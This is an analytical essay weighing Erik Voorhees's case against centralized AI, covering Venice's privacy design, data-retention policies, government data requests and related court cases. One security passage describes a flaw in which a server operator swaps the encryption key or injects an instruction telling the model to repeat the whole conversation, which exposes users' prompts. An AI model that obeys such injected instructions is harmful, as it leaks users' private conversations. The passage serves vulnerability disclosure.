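# Erik Voorhees's argument that centralized AI companies threaten free thought and expression

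## What does Erik Voorhees say is wrong with centralized AI?

Erik Voorhees is an American entrepreneur who became known through Bitcoin and now argues that a handful of AI companies have acquired power over how people think. He says people increasingly work out their ideas in conversation with AI models. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic own the leading models, he argues, and can read the conversations and decide what the models will answer. He concludes that there must also be AI that anyone can use without permission from an owner or a government. Since 2024 he has run Venice, a company that sells AI on that promise.

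Voorhees's first well-known venture was SatoshiDice, a bitcoin gambling site launched in 2012. He sold it the next year and in 2014 founded ShapeShift, where customers could swap one cryptocurrency for another. In March 2024 ShapeShift paid $275,000 to settle US Securities and Exchange Commission charges that it had acted as an unregistered dealer. The company neither admitted nor denied the findings. Two months later Voorhees launched Venice, an app for chatting with AI models and generating images. It had six employees and he was its only investor, according to The Block's *ShapeShift founder Erik Voorhees launches generative AI platform Venice* (2024). He published an essay with the launch, *The Separation of Mind and State*. The title is his name for the aim that no central power should control machine intelligence.

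Voorhees's argument uses several terms that need defining. *Inference* is running a trained model to answer a prompt. A *centralized AI company* owns its models, runs them on servers it controls and decides who may use them and how. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that others can run and alter it. (Voorhees usually says "open-source", though many of these developers don't release their training data.) *Permissionless* means usable by anyone without the approval of an owner or authority. A *refusal* is a model's declining to answer. Voorhees calls a refusal censorship when the provider has imposed it. That word is loaded, since many readers will associate it with governments silencing speakers and not with a company limiting its own product.

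### The argument in order

Voorhees argues as an advocate, and his reasoning is spread over an essay, some interviews and a funding announcement. It can be arranged as six premises and a conclusion.

1. People now do part of their thinking with AI. Chris (2025), in *Brainstorm, Summarize Documents, Research, Write, and Edit Your Text in Seconds*, interviewed Voorhees for the site Bitcourier in April 2025, and Voorhees spoke there of "the thoughts you develop with a machine mind". In March 2026 he added a contrast with social media. People post there expecting readers, whereas much of what they tell an AI they mean for nobody, because it is intimate or because it is a trade secret. The remark comes from a public conversation on X, transcribed in AlphaGrowth's *Venice Verifiable Privacy* (2026).

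2. A few companies run the models that most people use. Voorhees tends to take this as given. Teana Baker-Taylor, then Venice's chief operating officer, spelled it out in the abstract of a November 2024 conference talk, Devcon's *The Future of AI* (2024), where she warned that a few powerful companies could become "the arbiter of truth".

3. These companies store what users write. On a 2024 podcast by Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, Voorhees and Baker-Taylor described the stored conversations as honeypots, meaning collections valuable enough to attract thieves. Venice's funding announcement of July 2026 was blunter and accused other AI firms of "spying on you".

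4. They also restrict what the models will say. Axios quoted the essay on this in May 2024. Everyone who has used the leading apps, Voorhees wrote, has met their "weird, creepy, paternalistic censorship", and he asked: "Are you interacting with AI, or with a multi-billion dollar bias simulator?"

5. Governments can act through the companies. The Unchained episode raised the possibility that AI companies would censor their models to please the Chinese government and so gain entry to its market. By March 2026 Voorhees was speaking of how much information any government could pull on its own people through these tools.

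6. Nobody should hold a monopoly over mind. In the Bitcourier interview he ran through religion, language and money as things that people had fought to separate from the state, then asked: "shouldn't we also reject any monopoly over intelligence itself?"

Voorhees therefore concludes that open, permissionless AI must exist. He put this most firmly in an email at the launch, quoted in DL News' *Former Circle policy VP joins Bitcoiner Erik Voorhees in new AI venture*: "The only solution is open-source software and permissionless, decentralised architecture."

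The first five premises are factual claims, each of which evidence could support or undermine. The sixth is a value judgment that few people would reject as worded, but a problem arises when Voorhees combines it with the second. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete with one another, so they are not a monopoly. To get from "a few companies" to "a monopoly over intelligence", Voorhees must show that the companies restrict their models in much the same way, or that some outside force makes them do so. The state is the obvious candidate, so the argument depends more on the fifth premise than its place in his rhetoric suggests.

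The first premise is also open to objection. A model that refuses a request withholds help, but it does not stop anyone from thinking about the subject, just as a librarian who declines to fetch a book does not. Voorhees's argument is stronger the more people rely on that help to think at all, but he does not try to measure how much they do.

Storage and restriction are separate complaints, and a company could fix one without fixing the other. *Private inference* runs a model so that the operator cannot read the prompt, usually inside protected hardware. In the March 2026 conversation, Illia Polosukhin, a co-founder of the blockchain company NEAR, which supplied Venice with this technology, predicted that the leading labs would adopt it. Voorhees doubted that the labs would ever be private. Miller (2026) reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that OpenAI said in November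 2026 that it was testing the technique. If OpenAI adopts it, the fourth premise would still apply to users whose prompts are protected this way, but much of the third would not.

### A modest claim and a sweeping one

Voorhees has defended two claims, one much stronger than the other. The weaker one, which he made to the news site Decrypt in 2024, is that closed AI should not be the only option. This is easy to accept because it leaves OpenAI free to keep chat logs and Anthropic free to have its models refuse requests, provided that people who object can go elsewhere. It also requires little of governments. Voorhees said in March 2026 that no regulation needs to grant privacy, as long as the law allows people to hide things from the state, corporations and each other.

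The other thesis is that people now form their thoughts "at the permission of this dystopian apparatus". On this view, the harm has already happened and affects everyone who uses the leading products, whether or not they object. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with Venice's own success. People who dislike the leading products can switch to Venice, which reported 3 million users in April 2026. They can also download an open-weight model and run it themselves.

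Voorhees could answer that an alternative protects only the people who use it. Polosukhin said almost a billion people use AI every day, and Venice's users would be about one in three hundred of them even if they all logged in daily. That reply is fair, but it changes his accusation. Most people stay with the big providers because they want the strongest model, which is Polosukhin's explanation, or because they don't care about privacy, as Voorhees himself complained in the same conversation. Habit and indifference may well be dangerous, but they are different from needing permission.

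The modest version of the argument also has a problem. If Voorhees is asking only that open alternatives exist, they already do. The remaining fear is that somebody will take them away. Companies cannot easily do that to models whose parameters are already public, though governments might try.

### Companies, the state, or an alliance of the two

Voorhees criticized both governments and AI companies from the start. The title of his 2024 essay names the state, but the lines Axios quoted from it are about companies and their apps. In his launch email to DL News, he wrote that the "regulations and licensing regime" he expected for AI would harm the progress of civilisation. Baker-Taylor told The Block that both governments and commercial models threatened privacy. A year later, in the Bitcourier interview, Voorhees objected more generally to "central powers" and said that no "specific group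 of people" should monopolize society's foundational institutions, a phrase that covers both governments and companies.

In March 2026, Voorhees said that people who need privacy need it most from the government, "because the government is the most powerful adversary". He cited the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which restricts searches and seizures. He expected governments to outlaw private AI as it grew, with European governments acting first and the United States last because of its protections for speech. When the moderator asked for his "p(doom)", the probability he assigns to an AI catastrophe, he declined to give a number and said that he feared the state more than AI.

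His example of how companies and the state fit together was the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. He called it a charade because users can ask a company to delete their personal data, but other laws oblige the company to keep much of it for the authorities, often indefinitely. He is partly right, since the GDPR's right to erasure doesn't apply where another law requires a company to keep a record. But such laws commonly set a fixed period, so indefinite retention is the exception. He also leaves out the GDPR's restrictions on companies, such as limits on reusing personal data for their own purposes, which one would expect a critic of AI companies' data collection to count in the law's favour.

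Voorhees said that until AI systems become sentient, they serve a master, and that there are at least three candidates: the individual who uses the system, the company that runs it and the state. He called these mutually exclusive, which is doubtful. An accountant works for the client, follows the firm's policies and obeys tax law, and clients still get good service. How well the client is served depends on whose wishes prevail when they conflict, and how often they do. An AI model can be in the same position. If it can serve more than one party, the existence of company rules does not show that it has stopped serving the user, because that depends on what the rules are.

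The most defensible version of Voorhees's view concerns an alliance between AI companies and governments, which need not be a conspiracy. A company collects conversations for ordinary commercial reasons, and anyone with the power to demand them can then obtain them. In July 2026, Jesse Proudman, Venice's president and co-founder, told GeekWire that a breach, a disgruntled employee, a subpoena, or a change in government policy could expose such data. Two of the four are acts of government, and none requires the company to wish its users harm. In the March conversation, Polosukhin went further, saying there was a real possibility that governments would nationalize the AI companies because regulation would move too slowly.

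Voorhees's emphasis moved between 2024 and 2026 from paternalistic apps towards the state that might commandeer or ban them. This shift may not mean much, because the March 2026 remarks answered a question about regulators, and the funding announcement four months later, written for customers and investors, returned to criticizing companies that spy.

### What Voorhees stands to gain

Every premise in the list is also a reason to buy Venice's product. Voorhees told DL News that Venice had been his entire priority since the autumn of 2023, so the essay of May 2024 was a product launch as well as a manifesto. The sums have since become large. In July 2026 Venice raised $65 million, its first outside capital, at a stated equity valuation of $1 billion, as reported in The Block's *Venice AI raises $65 million Series A at $1 billion equity valuation* (2026). Dragonfly, an investment firm that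 specializes in cryptocurrency, led the round. The investors received 8.98% of the company and 1.5 million VVV, Venice's own cryptocurrency token. They also received warrants, which are rights to buy at a set price, for another 5 million VVV over eight years at a total cost of about $66.5 million. (Dividing $65 million by 8.98% gives a valuation nearer $724 million, and that is before counting the tokens, so the round billion deserves some caution.)

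Venice said that its annualized revenue was more than $70 million and that it had become profitable in the first quarter. Spartan Group's *Venice*, an investor's write-up published after the funding round, puts the revenue figure at more than $100 million. Venice's staff grew from roughly 15 to about 45 in a year.

The token gives the company a second way to profit from the argument. A holder whose tokens make up 1% of all the VVV locked up, or "staked", receives a yield and 1% of Venice's capacity for running models for as long as the tokens stay locked. Venice spends part of its revenue buying back and destroying tokens, which reduces the supply. It holds more than 30 million of the roughly 80 million tokens in existence, and the price rose by more than 700% in the first half of 2026. If more people come to believe that centralized AI is dangerous, Venice can expect more subscribers and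 more valuable token holdings. Spartan Group describes considerable dissent among token holders and users over the decision to sell equity.

Voorhees's financial interest in Venice does not make his argument false, including his claim that OpenAI stores conversations. He had spent a decade trying to keep money out of government hands, so he may have founded Venice because he believed in it. The companies he attacks also have a financial interest in the opposite conclusion. But such an interest affects which facts a speaker mentions and how confidently, so the claims that most need checking are those that sell subscriptions and that outsiders cannot easily verify. Voorhees has similarly said that customers should not have to take a company's word for it, and admitted that Venice could not prove it did not keep users' prompts before it introduced end-to-end encrypted models in March 2026.

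The same test applies to facts that Venice's sales pitch leaves out. Venice offers closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic alongside the open-weight ones, passing requests on without the user's identity, so part of what it sells comes from the companies it warns against. Proudman told GeekWire that Venice keeps some safeguards against abuse and illegal activity. Venice also chooses which models to list, and it plans to spend its new funding on its own data center. Voorhees wants the app to reach "at least a few hundred million people". At that size, Venice would be a large company running models on servers it controls, under rules it has set. Its users would be relying on its encryption, and on their freedom to use an open-weight model elsewhere, to distinguish it from other large AI companies.

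## Does the comparison with Bitcoin and central banks hold?

Voorhees presents private AI as the next step in a series that began with religion and continued with language and money. He told Chris that the separation of church and state began several centuries ago. The cypherpunks, activists who promoted encryption as a protection against state surveillance, extended the effort to language in the 1990s, and Bitcoin's pioneers then extended it to money. He thinks the battle over machine intelligence may be the most important of this generation.

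Legislatures and courts separated church from state by changing the law, while the cypherpunks mostly wrote software. A government that intercepts a well-encrypted message can't read it, whatever its laws permit. The cypherpunks needed legal victories too, because the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export for much of the 1990s. Bitcoin also depends on software. Hoffman (2026), in *What the Cypherpunks Saw Coming*, places Venice in this tradition and argues that people must build privacy for themselves because nobody will grant it out of kindness.

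The religious example is awkward for Voorhees because it shows that removing state control can leave private control in place. The Catholic Church still has a pope, settles doctrine and expels dissenters, and in the United States separation from the state gives churches legal protection to do such things. If AI companies are the churches in this comparison, separating mind from state would protect Anthropic's right to decide what its model Claude refuses to discuss.

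Voorhees's best reply is that a church's authority is tolerable when believers can leave and anyone can found a rival without a licence. He wants the same for AI. I think this is right, but it shifts the argument from whether a central authority exists to how easily people can avoid it. Bitcoin is his best example of a system people can use without relying on such an authority.

### How Bitcoin limits central control

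A Bitcoin payment is a digitally signed message. Miners, who run specialized computers, gather payments into blocks and compete to add the next block to a shared record. Anyone can run a *node*, a program that keeps the record and checks each new block against Bitcoin's rules. The node checks that the owner signed each payment, that nobody has already spent the coins, and that the miner has created no more new coins than the schedule allows. If a block breaks a rule, the node discards it, no matter how much computing power went into making it.

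Bitcoin's rules cap the supply at 21 million coins. To raise the cap, someone would have to persuade the people who run nodes to install different software, and those who declined would carry on with the old currency. A majority of miners could keep a person's payments out of the record, but they could not make other people's nodes accept counterfeit coins.

In 2017 Voorhees backed a change to Bitcoin that most of the industry's large companies supported but could not impose. The plan, which would double the size of Bitcoin's blocks, was backed that May by more than 50 companies, including his own ShapeShift. Miners with over 80% of the network's computing power also supported it. Many users refused to install the new software, and in November Voorhees and five other backers called the plan off because they had not built enough consensus.

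### Where AI differs from money

In most countries, the central bank has a legal monopoly on issuing the national currency, and the government demands taxes in that currency. No law gives OpenAI a monopoly on chatbots. It holds its position because many people prefer its product. Voorhees's best answer is that a licensing regime of the kind he predicted in 2024 could turn a commercial lead into a legal privilege. That is a good reason to scrutinize licensing proposals, but it does not make today's AI companies resemble central banks.

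The cost of entry differs even more. A Bitcoin node runs on an ordinary computer with about a terabyte of storage. Training GPT-4, released in 2023, cost more than $100 million, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. A defender of Voorhees would object that this is the wrong comparison, because people can use AI without training a model, just as they can use Bitcoin without mining, which is also expensive and dominated by a few large groups. AI users can download an open-weight model and run it with free programs such as Ollama or llama.cpp. A capable machine is still expensive. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) puts the cheapest complete machine recommended by the security company Dragos at $6,950.

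The objection is fair, but miners and model developers have different kinds of influence. A miner only assembles payments into blocks, and any valid block works as well as another, whereas a developer decides what a model learns and what it refuses to do. Someone who runs the model at home inherits those decisions and can undo some of them by retraining it, but that takes skill and more computing power than running it.

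Users can also verify much less about an AI model than about a Bitcoin payment. Anyone running a Bitcoin node can check definitively whether a payment follows the rules. A user of an open-weight model can compute a digital fingerprint of the file to confirm that it is the one the developer published, but the fingerprint does not reveal whether the developer trained the model to mislead people about some subject. Voorhees could point out that outsiders can at least test a published model for as long as they like, knowing that nobody will alter it between tests. He told Chris that Venice stress-tests models for censorship and rejects some. Venice's customers then rely on the company's judgment.

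Switching AI providers is easier than leaving a national currency. A ChatGPT customer can switch to Claude in an afternoon, while someone who moves all her savings into bitcoin still owes her taxes in dollars. A central bank can also reduce the value of everyone's savings by creating money, whereas a change to ChatGPT doesn't affect people who use another model. Voorhees's best reply is that a provider can change its product without its customers' consent. In August 2025, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying customers within days after complaints. If GPT-4o had been an open-weight model, the people who liked it could have kept running it, just as Bitcoin's users kept the old block size.

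The comparison works best in that reply. An open-weight model on one's own computer resembles a Bitcoin node because no company can read the prompts, withdraw the model or change its rules. A company that hosts models for other people is closer to a Bitcoin exchange, which holds customers' coins and can freeze their accounts.

Voorhees was in that position at ShapeShift, a company that stood between Bitcoin and its users. ShapeShift originally let people trade without opening an account, but it began demanding identity documents in 2018, even though Bitcoin itself remained permissionless. It dropped the demand in 2021 by sending trades through decentralized protocols. Hoffman, although a supporter, concedes that Venice "isn't a true protocol" and has centralized operators.

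### Following one prompt through Venice

Suppose a woman who has just lost her job asks Venice whether a clause in her contract is enforceable. In Venice's ordinary service, her browser encrypts the question and sends it to Venice's *proxy*, a server that relays requests. The encryption protects the question from eavesdroppers on the way, but it ends at the proxy, where the text is readable. Venice then sends the text to a computer whose graphics processor runs the AI model, often in another company's data center. The answer returns by the same route, and her browser stores the conversation.

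Venice can therefore read her question as it passes through, although it says it does not store or log it. Voorhees told Chris that Venice also has users' email and internet addresses, but that these can easily be pseudonymous. According to NEAR AI, one of the companies that supply Venice's private inference, the operator of the graphics processor sees the readable text of that conversation but not her history or identity. The operator may still see her name if she pastes in the whole contract.

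SiliconANGLE's *Venice raises $65M at $1B valuation for private, uncensored AI* (2026) reports the company's claim that, with no central store of prompts, there is nothing to breach, subpoena or sell. This is too strong, because *Privacy*, in Venice's technical documentation, lists the other data the company may process: account or wallet identifiers, internet addresses, times of requests, the model chosen and the amount of text. A court could demand any of this data that Venice keeps. The records would not contain the woman's question, but they could show that she used Venice on the night she was dismissed.

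Voorhees admitted in 2024 that Venice's privacy was imperfect. The model has to work on readable text, so somebody's computer has to have it. Venice now offers four levels of protection:

| Level | Who can read the prompt | What protects it |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | Venice in passing, and the model's provider | Venice withholds the user's identity from the provider |
| Private | Venice in passing, and the operator of the graphics processor | Contracts that forbid keeping the text |
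| TEE | Venice in passing, and the software inside protected hardware | Hardware that isolates the text from the machine's operator |
| E2EE | By design, only the software inside protected hardware | Encryption on the user's own device, plus the isolation |

A TEE, or *trusted execution environment*, is a sealed-off part of a computer whose contents the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. E2EE is *end-to-end encryption*. Venice's *TEE & E2EE Models* explains that a prompt sent to a TEE model still reaches Venice as readable text, and that only the E2EE level is meant to prevent this. But E2EE works only for text models, and it disables web search, memory and other features that need readable text outside the sealed area.

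### What a user still has to take on trust

Protected hardware is useful only if users can check that it is really there, which they do through *attestation*. The chip signs a certificate that identifies the software running inside the sealed area, and the user's device compares this with the fingerprint of software that outsiders have been able to inspect. The certificate must also include a new random number sent by the device, so that nobody can reuse an old certificate. If everything matches, the device encrypts the prompt with a key that belongs to the sealed area.

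Voorhees said in March 2026 that, as a result, users no longer need to trust Venice: "You can just trust math." The encryption's mathematics is sound, but users are also trusting Intel and NVIDIA, which make the chips, and whoever wrote and configured the software. Miller notes that the only professional audit of this software, in 2025, covered a component that both of Venice's suppliers use.

The checks can also be weaker than they look. Venice's sample code for developers accepts a certificate when Venice's own server reports that it is valid. Venice advises developers to check the chip maker's signature independently in any real product, but a developer who copies the sample and skips that step still has to trust Venice. The sample also encrypts the user's messages but not the model's earlier answers. Chat programs normally resend the whole conversation at each turn, so one built this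 way would send those answers back through Venice in readable form.

A security researcher known as KTibow found a more serious problem in November 2026. As Miller describes it, the key for encrypting the model's answer is sent in the unencrypted part of the request, which Venice's server rewrites every time. A dishonest employee or an intruder on the server could substitute a different key and read the answers. KTibow added that Venice or its supplier Phala could insert an instruction to repeat everything said so far, which would expose the prompts too. Four volunteer reviews since March, including Miller's own, had missed the flaw.

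Miller does not report that anyone exploited this vulnerability. But it means that the E2EE level, as it stood that month, did not deliver what Voorhees had promised in March, since users still had to trust Venice not to tamper with their requests. The openness Voorhees favours helped, because KTibow could study the published design, but the flaw had been open to inspection for months.

### The closed models he vowed not to sell

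In 2024 Voorhees vowed, "We will never provide Claude LLM," referring to Anthropic's model. By February 2026 he had reversed that position, and Venice was reselling models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Blockchain.News' *Venice Introduces Unlinkable Inference Layer for Pseudonymous AI Usage* (2026) quotes him describing Venice as a "VPN for AI" through which people could use those companies' products, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, under a pseudonym. (A VPN, or virtual private network, hides users' internet addresses from the sites they visit.)

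He justifies the resale as a privacy service, and it partly is one, because Anthropic receives the question about the employment contract without learning from Venice who asked it. Venice probably had a commercial reason too, since without Claude or ChatGPT it would lose customers who insist on the strongest model.

The proxy does much less to address the rest of Voorhees's complaint. Anthropic can still read the prompt, and Claude can still refuse to answer it. Anthropic could also stop serving Venice, which would cut off all of Venice's customers from Claude at once. They use Claude with Anthropic's permission, which is the arrangement Voorhees set out to replace. Bitcoin offers no real parallel, because bitcoin companies don't also sell discreet accounts at the central bank.

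### Planting secrets to catch the readers

Customers of a hosted model normally can't find out who has read their prompts. HD Moore, who created the hacking toolkit Metasploit and is now chief research officer at Dragos, devised a way to detect some of the readers. He published the results on 19 November 2026 in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026). His team put *canary tokens*, fake secrets that raise an alarm when somebody uses them, in about two million prompts. The tokens were unique web links and login keys for empty accounts at Amazon's cloud service, AWS. If a person or program followed a link or tried a key, the team knew which prompt they had read.

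Dragos ran the test from July to November and caught attackers stealing data from three companies that host AI models. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, reports that the earliest breach was in mid-July and that none of the three companies knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. They tested some of the planted keys within hours. Real customers' prompts passed through the same systems, so Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers copied those too.

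Some of the leaks involved no break-in. On one marketplace, where the cheapest seller wins each request, sellers could log customers' prompts, and some tried the keys they found. A Chinese AI lab's systems opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, and in about two-thirds of the prompts that Dragos had marked as not to be stored. The Chinese company MiniMax later said its security monitoring had extracted and opened links from some customers' requests. It switched the mechanism off where it had found it, and said it had found no sign of prompts or answers reaching outsiders.

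OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many hosting companies, responded by removing three of those companies. It also withdrew the "zero data retention" label, a promise that the host does not keep prompts, from 125 of the model services it lists, in some cases as a precaution. Neither Dragos nor OpenRouter named the companies, but Miller reports that the three removed were apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala.

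Phala supplies protected hardware for Venice's TEE and E2EE levels, but this does not show that anyone took prompts from Venice's customers, and Miller does not claim that anyone did. Miller says Phala's breached server was running in a developer mode, which bypassed the hardware protection that should have stopped the theft. In a separate incident between 6 and 8 November, an attacker broke into NEAR AI, which also supplies Venice, and ran malicious code through a control route that the company had left without a password. Both suppliers had the right hardware but had set up the software around it insecurely.

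Moore's method would have missed anyone who copied prompts but ignored the keys left as bait, so the three breaches are a minimum. They also bear on Voorhees's remark in March that offering privacy is "not technically difficult because it just means you don't save the prompts". Some of the requests the attackers took were labelled zero-retention, but Moore wrote that "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside". The attackers were copying prompts as they arrived, so a host's promise to delete them afterwards made no difference.

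Dragos thinks people who don't run their own models are safest dealing directly with the company that runs the model, because every intermediary is another place where a prompt can leak. This advice counts against using Venice, which is an intermediary. If the woman with the employment contract takes her question straight to Anthropic, fewer companies can read it, but Anthropic can link it to her account. Reaching Claude through Venice may keep Anthropic from learning her name, but Venice's server also handles the text. Her choice depends on whether she worries more about a leak or about Anthropic having a record in her name.

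## Do AI companies watch and steer what people think?

In a launch note for Venice, Voorhees wrote that whatever people type into the leading chatbots is "stored forever, attached to your identity, and shared with governments". He exaggerates the sharing with governments more than the storage.

Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), a ChatGPT conversation stays in the user's account until they delete it. OpenAI promises to remove a deleted conversation within 30 days, unless the law requires OpenAI to keep it, the account has been banned, or OpenAI has already stripped the conversation of identifying details to improve its models. OpenAI may train on consumers' chats unless they opt out. It also monitors content for misuse and personalizes ads on its Free and Go plans.

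By default, Google has deleted Gemini conversations after 18 months. If a human reviewer has looked at a conversation, Google detaches it from the account and may keep it for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original. Anthropic keeps chats for up to five years when users let it train on them, and otherwise removes deleted chats within 30 days. It keeps all conversations with its Fable 5 model for 30 days, on every platform, so that software can look for patterns of misuse.

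Some large companies are moving towards privacy and others away from it. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026) reports that Google will train on material people upload through Search unless they opt out. Apple handles AI requests on the user's device where it can and sends harder ones to servers whose contents it says it can't see. Meta has begun to offer a similar mode for private chats.

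### How often governments ask

"Shared with governments" is the least accurate part of Voorhees's sentence. The table shows how many government requests OpenAI received in three half-years, according to the late 2024 and late 2025 editions of its *Report on Government Requests for User Data* and its *Trust & transparency* page.

| Period | Data other than content | Content of conversations | Emergencies |
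|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI answered 62 of the 75 requests for content and disclosed data from 84 accounts, or roughly one for every ten million of the more than 800 million people using ChatGPT each week. Anthropic received no requests in the first half of 2025. These counts may miss secret national security demands, which US companies can report only in broad ranges. Anthropic reported between 0 and 99 such demands for 2024.

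Voorhees could point to the trend. Requests for content rose elevenfold in 18 months, much faster than ChatGPT's audience.

Companies can also volunteer information. OpenAI promises in its *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) to answer governments only on valid legal process or when someone's life or physical safety is in danger. But its privacy policy also lets it give data to the authorities if it decides, "in our sole discretion", that a user has broken its terms. It sent 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, which few people would object to.

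The public often pushes AI companies to disclose more about their users. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it had banned the attacker's account months earlier without telling the police, and Canadian ministers demanded an explanation. Such demands will push companies to read and report more conversations. Voorhees fears that outcome, but it can happen because voters want to prevent murders, even if no government is trying to control thought.

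A class action filed in May 2026 alleges that OpenAI shared ChatGPT users' data with Meta and Google, but this remains unproven. OpenAI says that it never sells data and doesn't share conversations with advertisers or marketing partners. Its privacy policy does allow it to give marketing partners "limited information", some of it through cookies. Both can be true if that information excludes conversations.

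### When deleting a chat does not delete it

In May 2025, a court overrode OpenAI's deletion promise by ordering the company to preserve consumers' chats, including those that users had deleted. The order came in a copyright infringement lawsuit by The New York Times and other publishers. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the obligation ended on 26 September, but the company was still holding some chats dating from April to September for the litigation. By OpenAI's count, the publishers at one point demanded 1.4 billion conversations. Notebookcheck reported that the court eventually ordered the company to hand over about 20 million anonymized conversations.

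This supports Voorhees's view that a stored conversation is available to anyone who can compel its release. It fits less well with his view that companies and the state work together, since a newspaper wanted the chats and OpenAI fought the demand. His preferred remedy of not storing conversations would have worked, because the order did not affect business customers with a zero-retention agreement, whose prompts OpenAI had never stored.

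### Who benefits from a user's ideas?

In September 2026 two mathematicians had an experience close to what Voorhees fears could happen with trade secrets. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, had spent almost a year on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. They put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. On 8 September OpenAI announced that a team of its AI agents, set to work after staff heard rumours of a solution, had solved the problem in 88 hours.

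Buckmaster had asked OpenAI whether its model had seen or been trained on those sessions. OpenAI replied that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer when he asked again about training. Buckmaster said he was accusing nobody. In a public explanation quoted in Willison (2026), *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, OpenAI said it had accessed no specific user data to solve the problem, but could not rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's usage had helped improve its models.

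The next day OpenAI went further, telling The New York Times that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts "over the last two months" to have influenced the system. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports both statements. The denial covers only the period since July, which leaves out most of the project.

None of this shows that OpenAI used the pair's ideas, and OpenAI says the two proofs differ significantly. But the episode does expose a weakness in de-identification. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, OpenAI separated chats from users' accounts and filtered out certain identifying details before using them to train some earlier models. That may protect someone who asks about an embarrassing rash, but it does little for a mathematician who wants to keep his idea secret.

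Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reports that Andreas Thom, a mathematician in Dresden, made a similar complaint about another OpenAI proof. On 29 June he had switched off training on his chats, but the setting does not cover earlier chats and he cannot check that it works. Thom, too, says he has no proof that OpenAI used his work.

### Chats as evidence in court

Bradley Heppner, an executive who pleaded not guilty to securities fraud, used Claude in 2025 to prepare reports on his possible defence. His lawyers argued that prosecutors could not read the reports. The federal judge Jed Rakoff disagreed in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (2026), because attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer, and Claude is not a lawyer. Rakoff added that Heppner could not reasonably have expected confidentiality, because Anthropic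 told users in its privacy policy that it collected their prompts and might disclose them.

The law is not settled. In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) call the ruling flawed and warn that it threatens the access to legal services that AI can provide. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) contrasts the ruling with a Michigan case in which the court protected the material of a woman who used ChatGPT while representing herself.

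Private AI would probably not have protected Heppner. FBI agents found the documents when they searched his home with a warrant, so they didn't need Anthropic's help. If he had used Venice, a search of his laptop could have turned up anything it had stored in his browser.

### What the Constitution leaves open

Voorhees invoked the Fourth Amendment in March, and his talk of censorship is persuasive partly because it evokes the First. Both amendments restrain the government. *Silenced by Design* (El Touny, 2026), an essay that treats chatbots' refusals as a form of censorship, quotes the First Amendment's opening words, "Congress shall make no law". So if Claude declines to write a pamphlet, Anthropic has not violated the user's constitutional rights, and forcing Anthropic to comply might violate the company's own rights. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a platform's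 choices about what to carry can be protected speech, though courts have not settled how far this applies to chatbots.

The First Amendment becomes relevant when an official pressures a company. In *NRA v. Vullo*, also from 2024, the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private firms into punishing speech the officials dislike. Voorhees worries about this kind of alliance between government and companies, and American law already forbids it when officials use coercion.

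OpenAI needs no warrant to read its customers' chats, because it is not the government. The Fourth Amendment also gives less protection to records that people have handed to a business, under a doctrine the Supreme Court developed in the 1970s. The Court made an exception for phone location history in 2018 and might do the same for AI chats. A federal statute generally requires police to get a warrant for the content of messages, but a company that finds something alarming on its own initiative can often report it. Voorhees is right that this leaves a gap. Legislatures could close it, but he has said no regulation is needed to grant privacy.

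### Do people hold back?

A *chilling effect* occurs when people avoid lawful questions or speech because they think someone is watching. The legal scholar Jon Penney looked for one on Wikipedia after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US internet surveillance in June 2013. Views of articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by roughly 20 to 30%, although reading them was legal.

There is little comparable evidence about chatbots. For a study published in 2024, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 19 users and found that they weighed privacy against usefulness, often with mistaken ideas about where their data went. That shows people are uneasy, but not how many questions they avoid asking. ChatGPT's enormous audience suggests that fear isn't keeping people away altogether, though it may still keep them from raising certain subjects.

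This effect depends on what people believe about surveillance, whether or not they are right. If Voorhees convinces someone that governments receive every prompt, and she stops asking ChatGPT about her depression without switching to another service, he has contributed to the harm he describes.

### Governments as gatekeepers

In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using Fable, days after Anthropic had released it to the public. The government later lifted the ban, but the ban is still the best evidence for Voorhees's claim that people use centralized AI by permission. Officials could cut off users around the world by giving an order to one company, which they could not have done with an open-weight model already on people's computers. Venice stood to gain from the comparison. Its token rose 40% from its low that week, according to BanklessTimes' *Venice Token (VVV) Price Jumps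 as US Bans Anthropic Fable for Foreigners* (2026), although it had already been rising.

Later that month, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners. Bernama's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model After US Government Request* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it did so at the government's request. Stratfor's *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI To Limit Release of Next Frontier Model* (2026) describes the intended recipients as government-approved organizations, with a wider release to follow. The company and the state did act together here to control who could use a model, but neither report suggests that they were controlling the opinions it could express.

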